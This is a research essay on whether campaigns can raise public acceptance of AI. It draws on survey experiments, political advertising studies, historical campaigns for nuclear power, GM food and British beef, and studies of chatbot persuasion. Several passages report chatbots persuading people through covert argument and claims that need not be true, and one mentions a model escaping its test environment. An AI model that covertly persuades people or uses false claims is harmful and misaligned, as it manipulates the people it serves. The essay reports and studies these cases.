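Definitions may have more influence than names. The FrameWorks Institute, a nonprofit that advises advocacy groups on how to talk about social issues, tested explanations of AI and its biases with 7,867 US adults between July 2022 and March 2023. Some participants read a short message for at least 30 seconds, while a control group read nothing. According to the institute's *Methods Supplement Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026), a message describing AI as an echo of the interests of powerful people raised agreement that biased generative AI causes harm by 6.5 percent. Messages explaining how people build and run AI systems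 reduced the belief that AI doesn't need humans by about 4 to 6 percent, depending on the version.

FrameWorks Institute's *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026) recommends defining AI as a computer process that finds patterns in data and has no awareness or consciousness, partly because this definition seemed to reassure participants who had thought AI might one day take over society. The institute formed this impression from interviews and focus groups and did not measure the effect.

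The reassurance is also poorly founded, because a model does not need to be conscious to escape a test environment or help someone design a virus. People therefore learn very little about how dangerous AI is from a true statement about consciousness. An acceptance campaign could use this definition to make people less afraid without making any false claim, but this would not make them safer.

There is less evidence about who should deliver a message. Brodeur and colleagues attributed their texts to either a scientist or a news article, and the attribution clearly affected only one of the many outcomes they measured, interest in an AI-enabled fridge. But the news article was also reporting research, and neither source was selling AI, so the experiment provides little evidence about how people would react to the same text from Huang or Altman. Lundgren and Tallberg varied whether companies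 or governments would write the rules for AI, not who delivered the message.

AI Impacts found that appealing to experts can backfire. Of the arguments it tested, the one from expert opinion did worst at raising people's estimates of extinction risk. A commenter suggested this was because the argument gave 5 percent as an example of what experts believe. The median participant had started at 11 percent, so deferring to the experts would have meant lowering that estimate.

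None of these experiments compared the effects of the same favourable message when it came from an AI company, a government agency and an independent scientist. Far more Americans trust independent experts than AI companies to make decisions about AI, so this may be the most useful experiment that a supporter of acceptance messaging could fund. If the message had no effect when it came from a company, the industry could avoid spending money on such a campaign.

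### From a survey to a campaign

Unlike the public, survey participants have to focus on the message. The research using mock articles excluded people who spent less than 30 seconds on the page. Battiston and colleagues' participants couldn't continue until they had correctly answered questions about the politician's statement, and Hou and colleagues paid people $16.50 each and dropped those who did badly on a reading test. Suppose a message raises approval by 4 percentage points among people who read it, but only one in ten people who come across it read it. Average approval among everyone who came across it would then rise by 0.4 points, which an ordinary poll could not detect.

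Repetition could work in the other direction, since a campaign can reach the same person many times. In most of the experiments, participants saw a message once and answered questions straight afterwards. They may have repeated what they had just read, or guessed what the researchers wanted to hear. Most of these experiments did not measure how much of the effect remained after a few weeks.

Some of the organisations that ran these tests also wanted particular messages to succeed. FrameWorks tested 32 messages in its three surveys, but the supplement's charts show only results that support its recommendations. Those results are all about beliefs, although the surveys also asked about support for regulation. Readers can't tell from the charts how many messages failed, or whether any message changed people's views on policy. AI companies and campaign groups presumably run private tests too,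 and they have little reason to publish the failures. Preregistration, in which researchers announce their predictions and methods in advance, makes such failures harder to hide. Brodeur and colleagues, Hoes and Gilardi, and Battiston and colleagues all preregistered their studies, which is a good reason to give their results more weight.

The case for acceptance messaging has a more basic problem. It depends on the claim that advanced AI as such is acceptable, which hardly anyone has tested. The favourable messages were about energy savings, better health care, new jobs and socially good uses. Nobody in these experiments was asked whether they agreed that companies should build systems far more capable than today's despite some risk of catastrophe. People who approve of AI that saves energy could still oppose building such systems.

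*Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025) comes closest to testing how messages affect acceptance of AI. About 1,180 AI researchers and members of the public imagined working for a technology company ten years from now and believing that its largest model had experiences. Different groups read different versions of the scenario, including one with safeguards and one without, and then said whether they supported the project. The published statistics imply that the version people read accounted for about 12 percent of the variation in support, while whether they were researchers or members of the public accounted for only about 1 percent. The scenario was imaginary and was about a model with feelings, so the results may not apply to other risks. But if safeguards matter that much to people, a company would need to have actual safeguards in order to use them to win acceptance.

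## How long persuasion lasts, and what rival messages and chatbots change

Most survey experiments on AI measure opinion minutes after people read a message. A campaign for acceptance needs any change in opinion to last for months, until a council votes on a data centre or a legislature votes on a bill. By then, many people will have missed the message, ignored it, forgotten it or heard the opposite.

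A rough estimate of what remains comes from multiplying three numbers:

lasting change in average opinion = immediate effect × share of the public reached × share of the effect that remains

Suppose a message raises approval of AI by 5 percentage points among people who take it in. If 40 percent of the public take it in and a third of the effect remains some months later, average approval rises by 5 × 0.40 × 1/3, or about 0.7 points. A pollster would need about 40,000 people in each of two polls to tell a rise that small from chance.

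The same calculation can include opposing messages. Suppose critics run a warning that lowers approval by 8 points among the 30 percent of the public it reaches, and its effect fades at the same rate. The warning would lower average approval by 0.8 points, so the two campaigns together would leave AI very slightly less popular than before. This assumes that the effects add up, which they may not.

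### What political advertisements achieve

Political advertising is probably the best guide to how a mass campaign would do, and its effects are small even before they fade. Coppock, Hill and Vavreck (2020), in *The small effects of political advertising are small regardless of context*, tested 49 advertisements from the 2016 US presidential election in 59 experiments on 34,000 people. They showed some people a current campaign advertisement and others one for car insurance, then asked everyone about the candidates. On average, the campaign advertisements changed the share who intended to vote for a candidate by 0.7 percentage points in the direction the sponsor wanted, a difference that could be due to chance, and changed how favourably people rated the candidate by 0.05 points on a five-point scale.

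The researchers found little sign that the small average effect hid large effects on particular groups. Democrats, Republicans and independents responded by similar amounts, and attack advertisements worked about as well as positive ones. Warnings about AI may therefore have larger effects because of their subject or the particular texts used, rather than because they are negative.

Only four of the 59 estimates for favourability were statistically significant. If journals had published only those four, readers would have seen effects of up to half a point, about ten times the true average, and might have looked for special conditions to explain them.

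Hewitt, Broockman and colleagues (2024), in *How Experiments Help Campaigns Persuade Voters*, avoided this problem by analysing the complete archive of tests from one company, Swayable. Democratic and other left-leaning campaigns had paid it to test 617 advertisements on more than 500,000 people in 2018 and 2020. Participants watched either a campaign video or a public service announcement, then rated how likely they were to vote for the candidates. On a scale from 0 to 100, the average advertisement shifted the rating by 2.3 points in 2018, 1.2 points in the less prominent races of 2020, and 0.8 points in that year's presidential race.

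Advertisements may have had the smallest effect in the presidential race because most voters already had firm opinions of Donald Trump and Joe Biden. Many Americans are less sure what they think of AI, so advertisements about it might have a somewhat larger effect.

Participants in these tests watched the whole video because researchers asked them to. Hewitt and colleagues expect much smaller effects when the same advertisement interrupts a football match. According to *Errata for How Experiments Help Campaigns Persuade Voters*, they assumed that an effect of about 1.5 points in a survey would be about 0.015 points in the field, a hundredth as much. They based this conversion on earlier estimates from real elections, so it is only a rough guide. The effects of repeated showings can also add up.

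By those earlier estimates, television advertising costs about $200 for each net vote gained. At that price, Build American AI's planned $10 million of advertising would change the minds of about 50,000 people, or roughly 0.02 percent of American adults. Opinions of AI may be cheaper to change than votes, but they would have to be far cheaper for the effect of a campaign this size to show up in national polls.

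Campaigners also can't easily tell in advance which advertisements will work. Hewitt and colleagues checked whether features such as tone, emotion, new facts or the choice of messenger predicted success, and found that those that seemed to help in one set of elections often didn't in another. Some advertisements were still more effective than others, commonly by half the average effect. In the researchers' simulations of a typical Senate race, a campaign did best by spending 10 to 13 percent of its media budget on testing. A campaign to raise acceptance of AI could do the same, although testing mostly benefits whichever side can afford to show its best advertisement to the most people.

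### When people hear both sides

In one experiment from *Framing Public Opinion in Competitive Democracies* (2007), the political scientists Dennis Chong and James Druckman gave some participants arguments on one side of a plan to limit urban growth and gave others arguments on both sides. Strong arguments on opposite sides tended to offset each other, but a strong argument could beat a weak one. An argument's strength mattered more than how often people read it. Repeating a vague promise about AI's benefits may therefore do little to counter a specific complaint about electricity bills.

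In *Dynamic Public Opinion* (2010), Chong and Druckman separated the opposing messages by days or weeks. Most people gave more weight to the later message because the effect of the earlier one had faded. People who had thought carefully about the first message were more likely to stick with it.

A company that wants planning permission could take advantage of this by advertising in the week before the vote. Acceptance of advanced AI in general has no such deadline, so critics can always reply, and a company would have to keep paying for messages to keep opinion favourable.

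Outside experiments, people also choose what to read. Druckman, Fein and Leeper (2012), in *A Source of Bias in Public Opinion Stability*, let participants choose their own information about health care policy, and the first argument's effect did not fade as it usually does. Participants kept the opinion they had formed from that argument and resisted later ones, perhaps because they chose reading that agreed with it. If people form opinions about AI the same way, acceptance messages may come too late for the 52 percent of Americans who are already more concerned than excited about it.

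Corrections can undo persuasion too. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, asked 3,996 Americans to talk with a chatbot about a conspiracy theory they were unsure of. The chatbot could raise or lower belief in the theory, but later corrections reversed the increase. If people approve of AI because of a false claim about safety, a correction may reverse that approval just as easily.

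Advertising as much as AI's critics do may not return public opinion of AI to where it started, since Battiston and colleagues found that even a balanced statement increased demand for politicians to intervene.

### Persuasion by conversation

Chatbots change opinions much more than advertisements do, at least when people agree to talk to them. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) found that leading models were more persuasive than standard campaign advertisements in two survey experiments with 19,145 participants. In US trials described in PsyPost's *AI can change political opinions by flooding voters with real and fabricated facts*, a conversation of about six minutes moved support for a candidate by nearly four points on a 100-point scale.

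Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared chatbots with human persuaders. British participants rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, exchanged text messages with a person or an AI system for a median of 14 minutes, and rated it again. Other participants chatted about something non-political as a baseline. Ordinary people recruited online moved opinion by 4.7 points, professional canvassers by 6.9, elite debaters by 8.3 and AI by about 13. Among people who had opposed the policy, 48 percent supported it after talking to AI, compared with 24 to 34 percent after talking to a human.

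The debaters then spent about eight hours practising against the AI and studying what it would have said in their place. They improved only slightly, if at all. When the researchers made the AI write as briefly and slowly as a debater, its advantage over the coached debaters disappeared. The slower AI made about 12 factual claims per conversation, down from 37, and across all the groups, those who made more claims persuaded more. The claims did not have to be true to persuade people, which raises ethical problems for any company that uses a chatbot to promote AI.

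Most of the effect had faded when the researchers contacted 2,782 of the participants again five to ten months later. AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, which could be chance. In a separate experiment, AI persuaded people to give far more money to charity than professional fundraisers did, but about four and a half months later neither had a detectable effect on a new decision to donate.

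The illustration's retention rate of one third may therefore be too high for a message that people hear only once. At the retention rate for AI conversations, the lasting gain would be 0.3 points instead of 0.7.

Reach is an even bigger problem for chatbots. Suppose a company got 1 percent of the public to spend 14 minutes hearing a chatbot's case for AI. If that immediately raised their approval by 13 points, average approval across the public would rise by only 0.13 points. An advertisement that raised approval by 1 point among people who paid attention to it would raise the average by 0.4 points if 40 percent of the public paid attention.

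### Covert persuasion in everyday use

Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, sees no evidence that AI models are persuading people outside experiments, even though campaigns and intelligence agencies already have access to them. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, likewise argues that AI's ability to persuade may be hard to turn into real influence.

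Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, studied 3,160 registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota. Participants used a custom-built chatbot for ordinary tasks for four weeks. For the next eight weeks, the chatbot was instructed to argue against some participants' views on universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject came up naturally. The other participants used the chatbot without this instruction. Some of this second group then had one conversation in which a chatbot openly argued against their view.

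That single open conversation shifted support for a payment of $1,500 a month by 21 percentage points in the direction the chatbot argued. Eight weeks of covert argument shifted it by 1 point, though the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from −1.6 to 3.7 points. On a more sensitive measure that combined three questions, covert argument moved opinion by 0.05 points on a five-point scale. A single campaign advertisement had about the same effect on favourability in Coppock and colleagues' experiments.

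*A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes between receiving a message and accepting it, and the covert chatbot did poorly on both. Forty percent of the people it was supposed to persuade never had a conversation that mentioned basic income, even after the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to encourage one. Among people who did receive its arguments, the estimated shift was still less than a fifth of that from an open conversation, perhaps because a passing remark about basic income is easy to ignore in a chat about household budgets.

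The gap between 1 point and 21 is partly due to timing, because the researchers measured the 21-point effect of the open conversation immediately. If it faded as much as the effect of AI did in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, about 3 points would remain after ten months.

Participants also rated the covert chatbot as slightly more biased and were slightly less willing to keep using it or recommend it. An AI company that secretly used its own product to improve people's opinion of AI could lose customers while persuading hardly anyone.

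The table compares the main results. Effects are in percentage points or points on a 100-point scale, "n.s." means not statistically significant, and a dash means there is no later measurement.

| Study | Message | What the researchers measured | First effect | Months later |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Coppock and colleagues | Presidential advertisements, 2016 | Share intending to vote for a candidate | 0.7 (n.s.) | – |
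| Hewitt and colleagues | One video advertisement, 2018 and 2020 | Likelihood of voting for a candidate | 0.8 to 2.3 | – |
| Hackenburg and colleagues | Text conversation with a human persuader | Agreement with a policy | 7.3 | 0.4 (n.s.) |
| Hackenburg and colleagues | Text conversation with AI | Agreement with a policy | 12.9 | 1.9 |
| Velez and colleagues | One open conversation with AI | Share supporting a basic income | 21 | – |
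| Velez and colleagues | Eight weeks of covert argument by AI | Share supporting a basic income | 1 (n.s.) | – |

### Whether chatbots could raise acceptance of AI

Neither of the large chatbot studies was about AI, so neither shows by itself that conversations with a chatbot can raise acceptance of it. People may be suspicious of a chatbot that argues for its own industry. But people who already use chatbots might trust one to explain how AI works, and they may ask about AI more often than about basic income.

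Silva Luna and colleagues' chatbot experiment was about AI, but it found only an indirect effect on trust. This is a much weaker result than a shift of 13 or 21 points, although the researchers were testing different ways of presenting AI and did not instruct a chatbot to persuade people.

In a side experiment by Velez and colleagues, participants discussed social media with the chatbot, which presented a favourable view to some and a balanced view to others. Those who heard the favourable view came away more positive, and about 60 percent of the difference remained three weeks later. This result may not apply to advanced AI, because participants had probably used social media for years, and few people expect it to cause a catastrophe on the scale that some researchers fear from advanced AI.

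Chatbots may also be better at weakening people's views than strengthening them. In *AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes*, personalised conversations about issues such as housing and immigration made people less confident in their views for up to 21 days, but attempts to strengthen those views failed. A chatbot might make an opponent of data centres less certain without giving a mild supporter more reason to speak up at a planning meeting.

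### Competition from events

Messages also compete with events, which people learn about without paid advertising. A worker whose employer replaces her team with AI sees the job losses firsthand, and her friends will hear about them too. News of a serious safety incident would reach millions of people.

American opinion has changed by far more than the 0.7 points in the illustration. In Pew's surveys, concern about AI rose by 14 points between 2022 and 2023 and has stayed at about that level since. A single message that faded like those in the experiments could not have kept concern high for three years. Something probably kept renewing that concern, perhaps steady news coverage or people's own experience of AI at work.

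Researchers could measure the effect of a safety incident more directly if a survey were already under way when it occurred. If news broke on a Wednesday that a model had escaped its test environment, they could compare people interviewed on Tuesday with similar people interviewed on Thursday. They could then interview both groups again months later to see whether the effect faded as quickly as an advertisement's.

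Job losses are harder to study because they build up slowly. Researchers would have to follow opinion in towns where employers had replaced many workers with AI and in similar towns where they had not. They could also show people in both kinds of town the same advertisement about AI creating jobs, to find out whether those who have just seen their neighbours laid off believe it.

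## Earlier campaigns for nuclear power, genetically modified food and British beef

The AI campaigns are too recent to show how years of acceptance messaging affect public opinion. Governments and companies ran such campaigns decades ago for nuclear power, genetically modified (GM) food and British beef, and most of the outcomes are known. The reasons for those outcomes are less certain, because nobody randomly chose who would see the messages. Researchers have also written more about campaigns that failed badly than about those that worked, so a fair comparison has to include some successes.

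### Atoms for Peace

In December 1953, President Dwight Eisenhower told the United Nations that the United States would share nuclear technology for electricity, medicine and farming. The US Information Agency, which ran the government's publicity abroad, promoted this "Atoms for Peace" programme with films and travelling exhibitions, arguing that the atom could bring prosperity as well as destruction.

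Japan was probably the hardest audience. In March 1954, less than nine years after the bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, fallout from an American hydrogen bomb test sickened the crew of a Japanese fishing boat. About a third of the population signed petitions against nuclear weapons. In November 1955, the agency and the newspaper Yomiuri Shimbun opened an exhibition in Tokyo that drew hundreds of thousands of visitors. US government surveys reportedly found that the share of Japanese who associated the atom with harm fell from 70 percent in 1956 to 30 percent in 1958.

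The sponsor ran these surveys itself, and they don't isolate the effect of the exhibitions from that of everything else that happened in those years. But the change was large, and Japan went on to build dozens of reactors. It helped the campaign that Japan had little oil or gas of its own, that a popular Japanese newspaper carried the message, and that almost nobody yet lived near a reactor.

American support for new nuclear reactors fell after the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, and most Japanese people turned against nuclear power after the Fukushima disaster in 2011. Some early promises about nuclear power had also been extravagant. In 1954 Lewis Strauss predicted electricity "too cheap to meter". He led the US Atomic Energy Commission, which both promoted and regulated nuclear power.

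### Nuclear waste at Yucca Mountain

In 1987, the US Congress chose Yucca Mountain, a desert ridge about 100 miles from Las Vegas, as the only site to study for burying the country's most radioactive waste. *The 1991 Nevada State Telephone Survey* (Flynn, Mertz and Slovic, 1991) polled 500 Nevadans in the spring of 1991. About 80 percent would have voted against the repository and 15 percent for it, and 90 percent thought Nevadans should have the final say.

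The American Nuclear Energy Council, an industry group, planned to spend $8.7 million over three years to persuade Nevadans that the Yucca Mountain nuclear waste project was safe, according to the Reno Gazette-Journal's *Friends, foes claiming support in polls on Yucca Mountain project* (1991). *Nevada Bets against Nuclear Waste* (Stauber and Rampton, 1995) describes the television advertisements, which began in October 1991 and were narrated by a popular former sportscaster. In one, a train rammed a truck carrying a waste container to show that the container would survive. In others, government scientists explained that nuclear waste would not explode.

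Three weeks later, a poll by the firm Decision Research, reported in *The Nevada initiative* (Flynn, Slovic and Mertz, 1993), found that 72 percent of Nevadans had seen the advertisements. Fewer than 15 percent of those viewers said the advertisements had made them more supportive of the repository, while 32 percent said less supportive. Almost half did not believe the advertisements.

This does not prove that the advertisements backfired. People who say that a message made them less supportive may be expressing a dislike they already felt. If the campaign had turned twice as many people against the repository as in favour of it, opposition should have risen. Instead, the share who said they would vote against it fell by about six points from the spring, to 74 percent. That drop is slightly larger than chance would usually produce, so the campaign may have won a few people over. But opponents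 still outnumbered supporters almost four to one.

Decision Research also worked for the State of Nevada, which was fighting the repository. An official on the project cited a university poll in which respondents were confident in the experts' opinions but also worried about the risks.

A utility executive then leaked the campaign's plans, and newspapers compared them with what the industry had said in public. The council's vice-president had testified that the purpose was strictly "to inform and educate the public", but the stated goal in the plans was to "reduce the public's concerns over safety". The plans also proposed hiring local reporters to present the industry's side to other journalists. Two Las Vegas disc jockeys also parodied each new advertisement, and a restaurant promoted its salad bar by pretending to put a tomato through the same crash tests.

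*Institutional Trust, Information, and Risk Perceptions* (Mushkatel and Pijawka, 1992) reports a survey of 701 people in the Las Vegas area the following summer, also done for the state. Among those who had seen or heard the advertisements, about 3 percent said they had more trust in the government to build the repository as a result, and almost 41 percent said they had less. In the area, 71 percent of people agreed that the repository was inevitable, yet 74 percent opposed it. A campaign can therefore convince people that a project is coming without making them accept it.

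During this survey, a magnitude 5.6 earthquake struck about 12 miles from Yucca Mountain, so the researchers could compare 273 people interviewed before it with 428 interviewed afterwards. The share who gave the repository the highest possible risk rating rose from 33 to 38.5 percent, which could be chance, but reached 51 percent when interviewers mentioned the earthquake. The share who called the issue extremely important rose from 59 to 68 percent. The survey did not follow people to see whether these immediate reactions lasted.

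The campaign's managers seem to have assumed that Nevadans worried mainly about crashes and explosions. Kunreuther, Easterling and colleagues had already surveyed 1,001 Nevadans and found that acceptance depended especially on the risk to future generations and on trust in the Department of Energy (*Public Attitudes toward Siting a High-Level Nuclear Waste Repository in Nevada*, 1990). A film of a truck surviving a crash addressed neither concern. Flynn, Slovic and Mertz blamed the campaign's failure on this misunderstanding, on the exposed attempt at manipulation and, above all, on the public's lack of trust.

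Some experts held an extreme version of the deficit model. Slovic, Flynn and Layman, in *Perceived Risk, Trust, and the Politics of Nuclear Waste*, quote one who called nuclear waste disposal "a non-risk" and thought its technical problems "embarrassingly easy" to solve. On that view, only the public needed correcting. But people could accept this estimate of the risk and still object that Congress had chosen Nevada despite its residents' protests.

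Most Nevadans still opposed the repository after the advertisements stopped. In a 1994 poll for the state, 69 percent were against it, according to the anti-nuclear newsletter WISE News Communique (1994). Ten years later, nearly 77 percent would have voted against it, according to the Las Vegas Sun (2004). The US government stopped funding the project a few years later.

### Towns that could refuse

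Finland and Sweden had to find sites for the same kind of waste, but their laws gave the chosen municipality a veto. In Sweden, the government could override the veto only in exceptional circumstances. The companies responsible for the waste held meetings, published studies and answered questions for years, knowing that a local council could end the project.

Voters in two Swedish towns rejected further studies, by about 71 percent in Storuman in 1995 and 54 percent in Malå in 1997. The Swedish company SKB left each town after its vote and then concentrated on places that were more willing. The council of Östhammar approved a repository by 38 votes to 11 in 2020. In Finland, the council of Eurajoki voted in favour of one by 20 to 7 in 2000.

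The veto probably made the companies listen, and it made agreeing less risky for residents. Something similar might have helped in Nevada, where 63 percent of Mushkatel and Pijawka's respondents said their trust in the Department of Energy would improve at least somewhat if the public or the state had more influence and control over the project. Openness might have helped as much as control, since 64 percent said the same about greater public access to the department's scientific information and decision-making. But people may overestimate how much either reform would change their minds.

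Other differences were important too. Östhammar and Eurajoki already had nuclear plants, so many residents worked at one or knew someone who did. Nevada had no nuclear power plants but had been the site of nuclear weapons tests. The Nordic companies also found acceptance partly by leaving the towns that refused, rather than persuading them. If the Swedish company had been forced to stay in Storuman, it might have done no better than the industry did in Nevada.

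### Genetically modified food

In June 1998, Monsanto, an American company that sold GM seeds, began an advertising campaign in Britain that cost about £1 million. It ran similar advertisements in other European countries. The advertisements said that GM crops could help feed the world and reduce the use of chemicals. They also told readers how to contact the company's critics, including Greenpeace, which was unusual for a company under attack.

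That autumn, the American pollster Stanley Greenberg told Monsanto in a memo that there was an "ongoing collapse of public support" for GM food in Britain. Greenpeace obtained and published the memo. British regulators later upheld several complaints that the advertisements were misleading. In October 1999, Monsanto's chief executive, Robert Shapiro, admitted that the company had probably "irritated and antagonized more people than we have persuaded".

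The timing makes it hard to tell whether the advertisements did any damage. In August 1998, a scientist said on British television that GM potatoes had harmed rats in his laboratory, and newspapers were campaigning against "Frankenstein food". British people had also learned two years earlier that official assurances about beef were wrong. Shoppers had little reason to take even a small risk, since Monsanto's crops mainly helped farmers control weeds and insects. They also couldn't easily avoid GM soya, because exporters mixed it with ordinary soya.

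In an experiment reported in *The biotechnology communication paradox*, Scholderer and Frewer (2003) gave consumers in Denmark, Germany, Italy and Britain different kinds of material about GM food, then let them choose between GM and conventional products. None of the information improved attitudes, and people who received it chose GM products less often than people who did not. The material probably reminded people of their existing views, which were mostly negative. Just seeing a labelled GM product did not have this effect.

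This gives reason to doubt that balanced information will win acceptance. It may not apply equally to AI. Many people have mixed or weak opinions of AI, so a reminder of it would bring to mind favourable thoughts as well as fears.

GM food also had some success in British shops. From 1996, two supermarket chains sold a tomato paste made from GM tomatoes. It carried a clear label, cost less for its weight than ordinary paste and for a while outsold it. The supermarkets withdrew it in 1999, when public hostility to GM food was at its height.

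*Enhancing Consumer Confidence in Agricultural Biotechnology and Genetically Engineered Food* (Powell, Blaine and Chapman, 2003) describes another attempt, on a farm in Ontario, Canada. From 2000 to 2002, a farmer grew GM sweet corn beside conventional corn, and the community learned about the project from posters, letters and pamphlets. In the first season, customers bought about three cobs of GM corn for every two conventional ones. Critics later pointed out that a sign above the conventional corn had asked shoppers if they would eat "wormy" corn, which weakens this evidence. Visitors to one farm shop are also not a random sample of the public.

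Shoppers could see that the genetically modified tomato paste was cheaper and the sweet corn had fewer insects, and conventional versions were sold alongside them. Monsanto's advertisements offered shoppers neither a noticeable benefit nor a choice.

In 2003, the British government tried consultation instead, sponsoring a national debate called "GM Nation?" with more than 600 public meetings and about 37,000 completed questionnaires. Among questionnaire respondents, 86 percent were unhappy with the idea of eating GM food. But people who feel strongly are more likely to attend a meeting. When independent evaluators surveyed a representative sample, 36 percent opposed GM food, 13 percent supported it and 39 percent did neither.

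The organisers had expected this problem and also recruited 77 people with no particular involvement in the issue. They met in small groups, spent two weeks learning about GM crops and met again. They came to see more potential benefits in medicine and for poor countries, but they also became more worried about the risks and more doubtful that anyone knew enough to proceed. The debate did not produce acceptance, although that was not its official aim. In 2004, the government approved one type of GM maize with conditions, but the company that owned it decided growing it in Britain was not worthwhile.

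### British beef

In 1986, British scientists identified bovine spongiform encephalopathy (BSE), or "mad cow disease", which destroys the brains of cattle. In 1989, an expert committee concluded that BSE was most unlikely to affect human health, but warned that the consequences would be extremely serious if this judgement was wrong.

Ministers and officials repeated the first half of that advice much more often than the second. The Ministry of Agriculture, which had to look after both farmers and consumers, led the effort. In May 1990, the minister, John Gummer, offered his four-year-old daughter a beefburger in front of television cameras to signal that British beef was safe.

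This worked in the sense that most British people kept eating beef. On March 20, 1996, the government announced that BSE had probably infected humans, after doctors found ten cases of a new and fatal brain disease in young people. Beef sales fell sharply, and the European Union banned British beef exports a week later. The disease eventually killed 178 people in Britain.

The Phillips Inquiry, an official investigation that reported in 2000, concluded that the government had not lied. Officials believed the risk to humans was remote, and they were preoccupied with preventing an alarmist reaction. The inquiry still called the campaign of reassurance a mistake, because people felt betrayed when they learned the truth and had less trust in later government statements about risk.

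The reassurance may also have made beef more dangerous. In 1989, the government banned the most infectious parts of cattle, such as the brain and spinal cord, from human food. The inquiry found that officials had not properly explained the possible risk to the people who carried out and enforced such measures, and that this contributed to a lack of rigour. A slaughterhouse worker who hears that beef is perfectly safe has less reason to remove every piece of spinal cord. Messaging meant to raise acceptance can therefore weaken efforts to contain a risk, even if it takes no money away from them.

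This case differs from Yucca Mountain and GM food because the campaign began with public trust and a technically defensible estimate. The mistake was to present an uncertain judgement as a fact. If officials had said that the risk was probably very small, that they could not rule it out and that this was why some parts of the animal were banned, fewer people might have eaten beef in 1990, but the public would have had less reason to feel deceived in 1996.

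### Acceptance that did rise

Like Toowoomba, where voters rejected the idea, San Diego in California planned to add purified wastewater to its drinking supply. Opponents called it "toilet to tap", and the city dropped the project in 1999. It later tried again with a long information programme, and in 2011 it opened a small demonstration plant where residents could see the treatment and read the test results. In the regional water authority's surveys, support rose from 26 percent in 2004 to 73 percent in 2012.

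Drought and the rising price of imported water probably helped, and the surveys did not all use the same wording, but the increase is too large to dismiss. San Diego's campaign could show people a finished process that the engineers already understood, and independent scientists had tested the water before the city asked anyone to drink it.

American support for nuclear power has recovered as well. It rose from 33 percent in 2013 to 44 percent in 2024 in a long-running academic survey reported in the American Nuclear Society's *America's voting public shows inertia on climate change*. The *2026 National Nuclear Energy Public Opinion Survey* (Bisconti, 2026) found 77 percent in favour in May 2026, matching the highest share in that series. The two polls ask different questions, so the difference between 44 and 77 percent doesn't measure how much support grew in those two years. The industry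 advertised during this period, but Bisconti also points to high concern about energy. Years without another major accident may have done more to raise support than any message.

### Whether knowledge brings acceptance

Many of these campaigns relied on the deficit model. *Science knowledge and attitudes across cultures* (Allum, Sturgis and colleagues, 2008) tested the model's central prediction using 193 national surveys carried out in 40 countries from 1989 onwards. Participants answered quiz questions, such as whether lasers work by focusing sound waves, and gave their views on science in general or on particular technologies. The researchers analysed the raw data rather than published results because journals are less likely to publish studies that find no effect.

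For each survey, they estimated this equation:

attitude = b₀ + b₁ × knowledge + b₂ × gender + b₃ × age + b₄ × education + error

The important number, b₁, measures how much more favourable people with more knowledge are than people of the same gender, age and education who know less. The researchers calculated 499 estimates of b₁ and combined them.

People who knew more general science were slightly more favourable to science overall. The link varied little between countries but a lot between technologies. *Testing the cultural-invariance hypothesis* (Sturgis, Brunton-Smith and colleagues, 2024) has since found a positive link in all but one of 144 countries. The deficit model therefore has some support, though some of its critics suggest it is simply wrong.

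But a campaign can gain little from such a weak link. A correlation of 0.1, for example, would mean that knowledge accounted for only 1 percent of the variation in attitudes. Causation may also run the other way, because people who like science have more reason to learn about it. And the link is least dependable on controversial subjects, where a campaign would need it most. Allum and colleagues cite British research in which people with more scientific knowledge were more favourable to science in general but less favourable to research on human embryos. In another study they cite, well-informed people held both the most positive and the most negative views of agricultural biotechnology.

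This fits the polls on AI, in which people who say they know a great deal about it are both more excited and more concerned. A campaign that teaches people about AI may strengthen their opinions without making them more favourable.

### Why trust is easier to lose than to gain

In 1993, Slovic asked 103 students to imagine 45 news reports about a nuclear power plant and rate how much each would raise or lower their trust in its managers. Bad news, such as a cover-up of safety problems, lowered trust much more than good news raised it. The only favourable report with a large effect described a board of local citizens and environmentalists being given the legal power to shut the plant down if they thought it unsafe.

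Slovic suggested several reasons for the difference. Accidents and lies are specific events that make the news, while a year of safe operation gives reporters little to cover. People also tend to find bad news more believable than good news. Once they distrust a company, they avoid it, so they have fewer chances to discover that it has improved.

The Las Vegas survey found a similar pattern. Mushkatel and Pijawka asked people whether new information from a neutral source would change their view of the repository's risks. About 56 percent said it probably would if the source said the risks were greater than they thought, and 46 percent if it said the risks were smaller. Only 33 percent said information from the Department of Energy would probably change their view.

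The difference varies from person to person. *New Information and Social Trust* (2002) reports two surveys on the nuclear industry and the food supply in which people's reactions depended on both whether the news was good or bad and how much they had trusted the industry beforehand. Existing trust can protect an organisation from some bad news, and good news may not help if people already distrust the organisation.

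In *Communicating about the Risks and Benefits of Genetically Modified Foods* (2003), Frewer, Scholderer and Bredahl gave 1,405 consumers in four European countries information about GM food and varied its apparent source between industry, government and a consumer organisation. People's trust in the source depended largely on what they already thought of GM food, and it did little to change their reaction to the information. If the same is true of AI, hiring an independent scientist to deliver the industry's message might mainly make opponents suspicious of the scientist.

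These results can be reconciled, because people's trust in Slovic's study changed with what the plant's managers did, while Frewer and colleagues varied only the source to which the information was attributed. A company may be able to earn trust by giving outsiders the power to shut down its systems, even if it can't do so by choosing a different spokesperson.

### From supplying numbers to making people partners

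Risk communicators learned some of this from their own failures. Fischhoff (1995), in *Risk Perception and Communication Unplugged*, divides the field's first 20 years into stages, each based on a belief about what would be enough:

1. **Getting the numbers right.** Engineers reduce the risk and tell the public nothing. This often works, but if the risk becomes controversial, people wonder why nobody mentioned it.
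2. **Telling people the numbers.** Raw estimates confuse people. They also contain value judgements, such as whether to count deaths or lost years of life, which gives more weight to the young.
3. **Explaining the numbers.** This works better when the communicator chooses the few facts that affect a decision. An analysis of one artery operation found that only a few of its many possible side effects should make a practical difference to patients.
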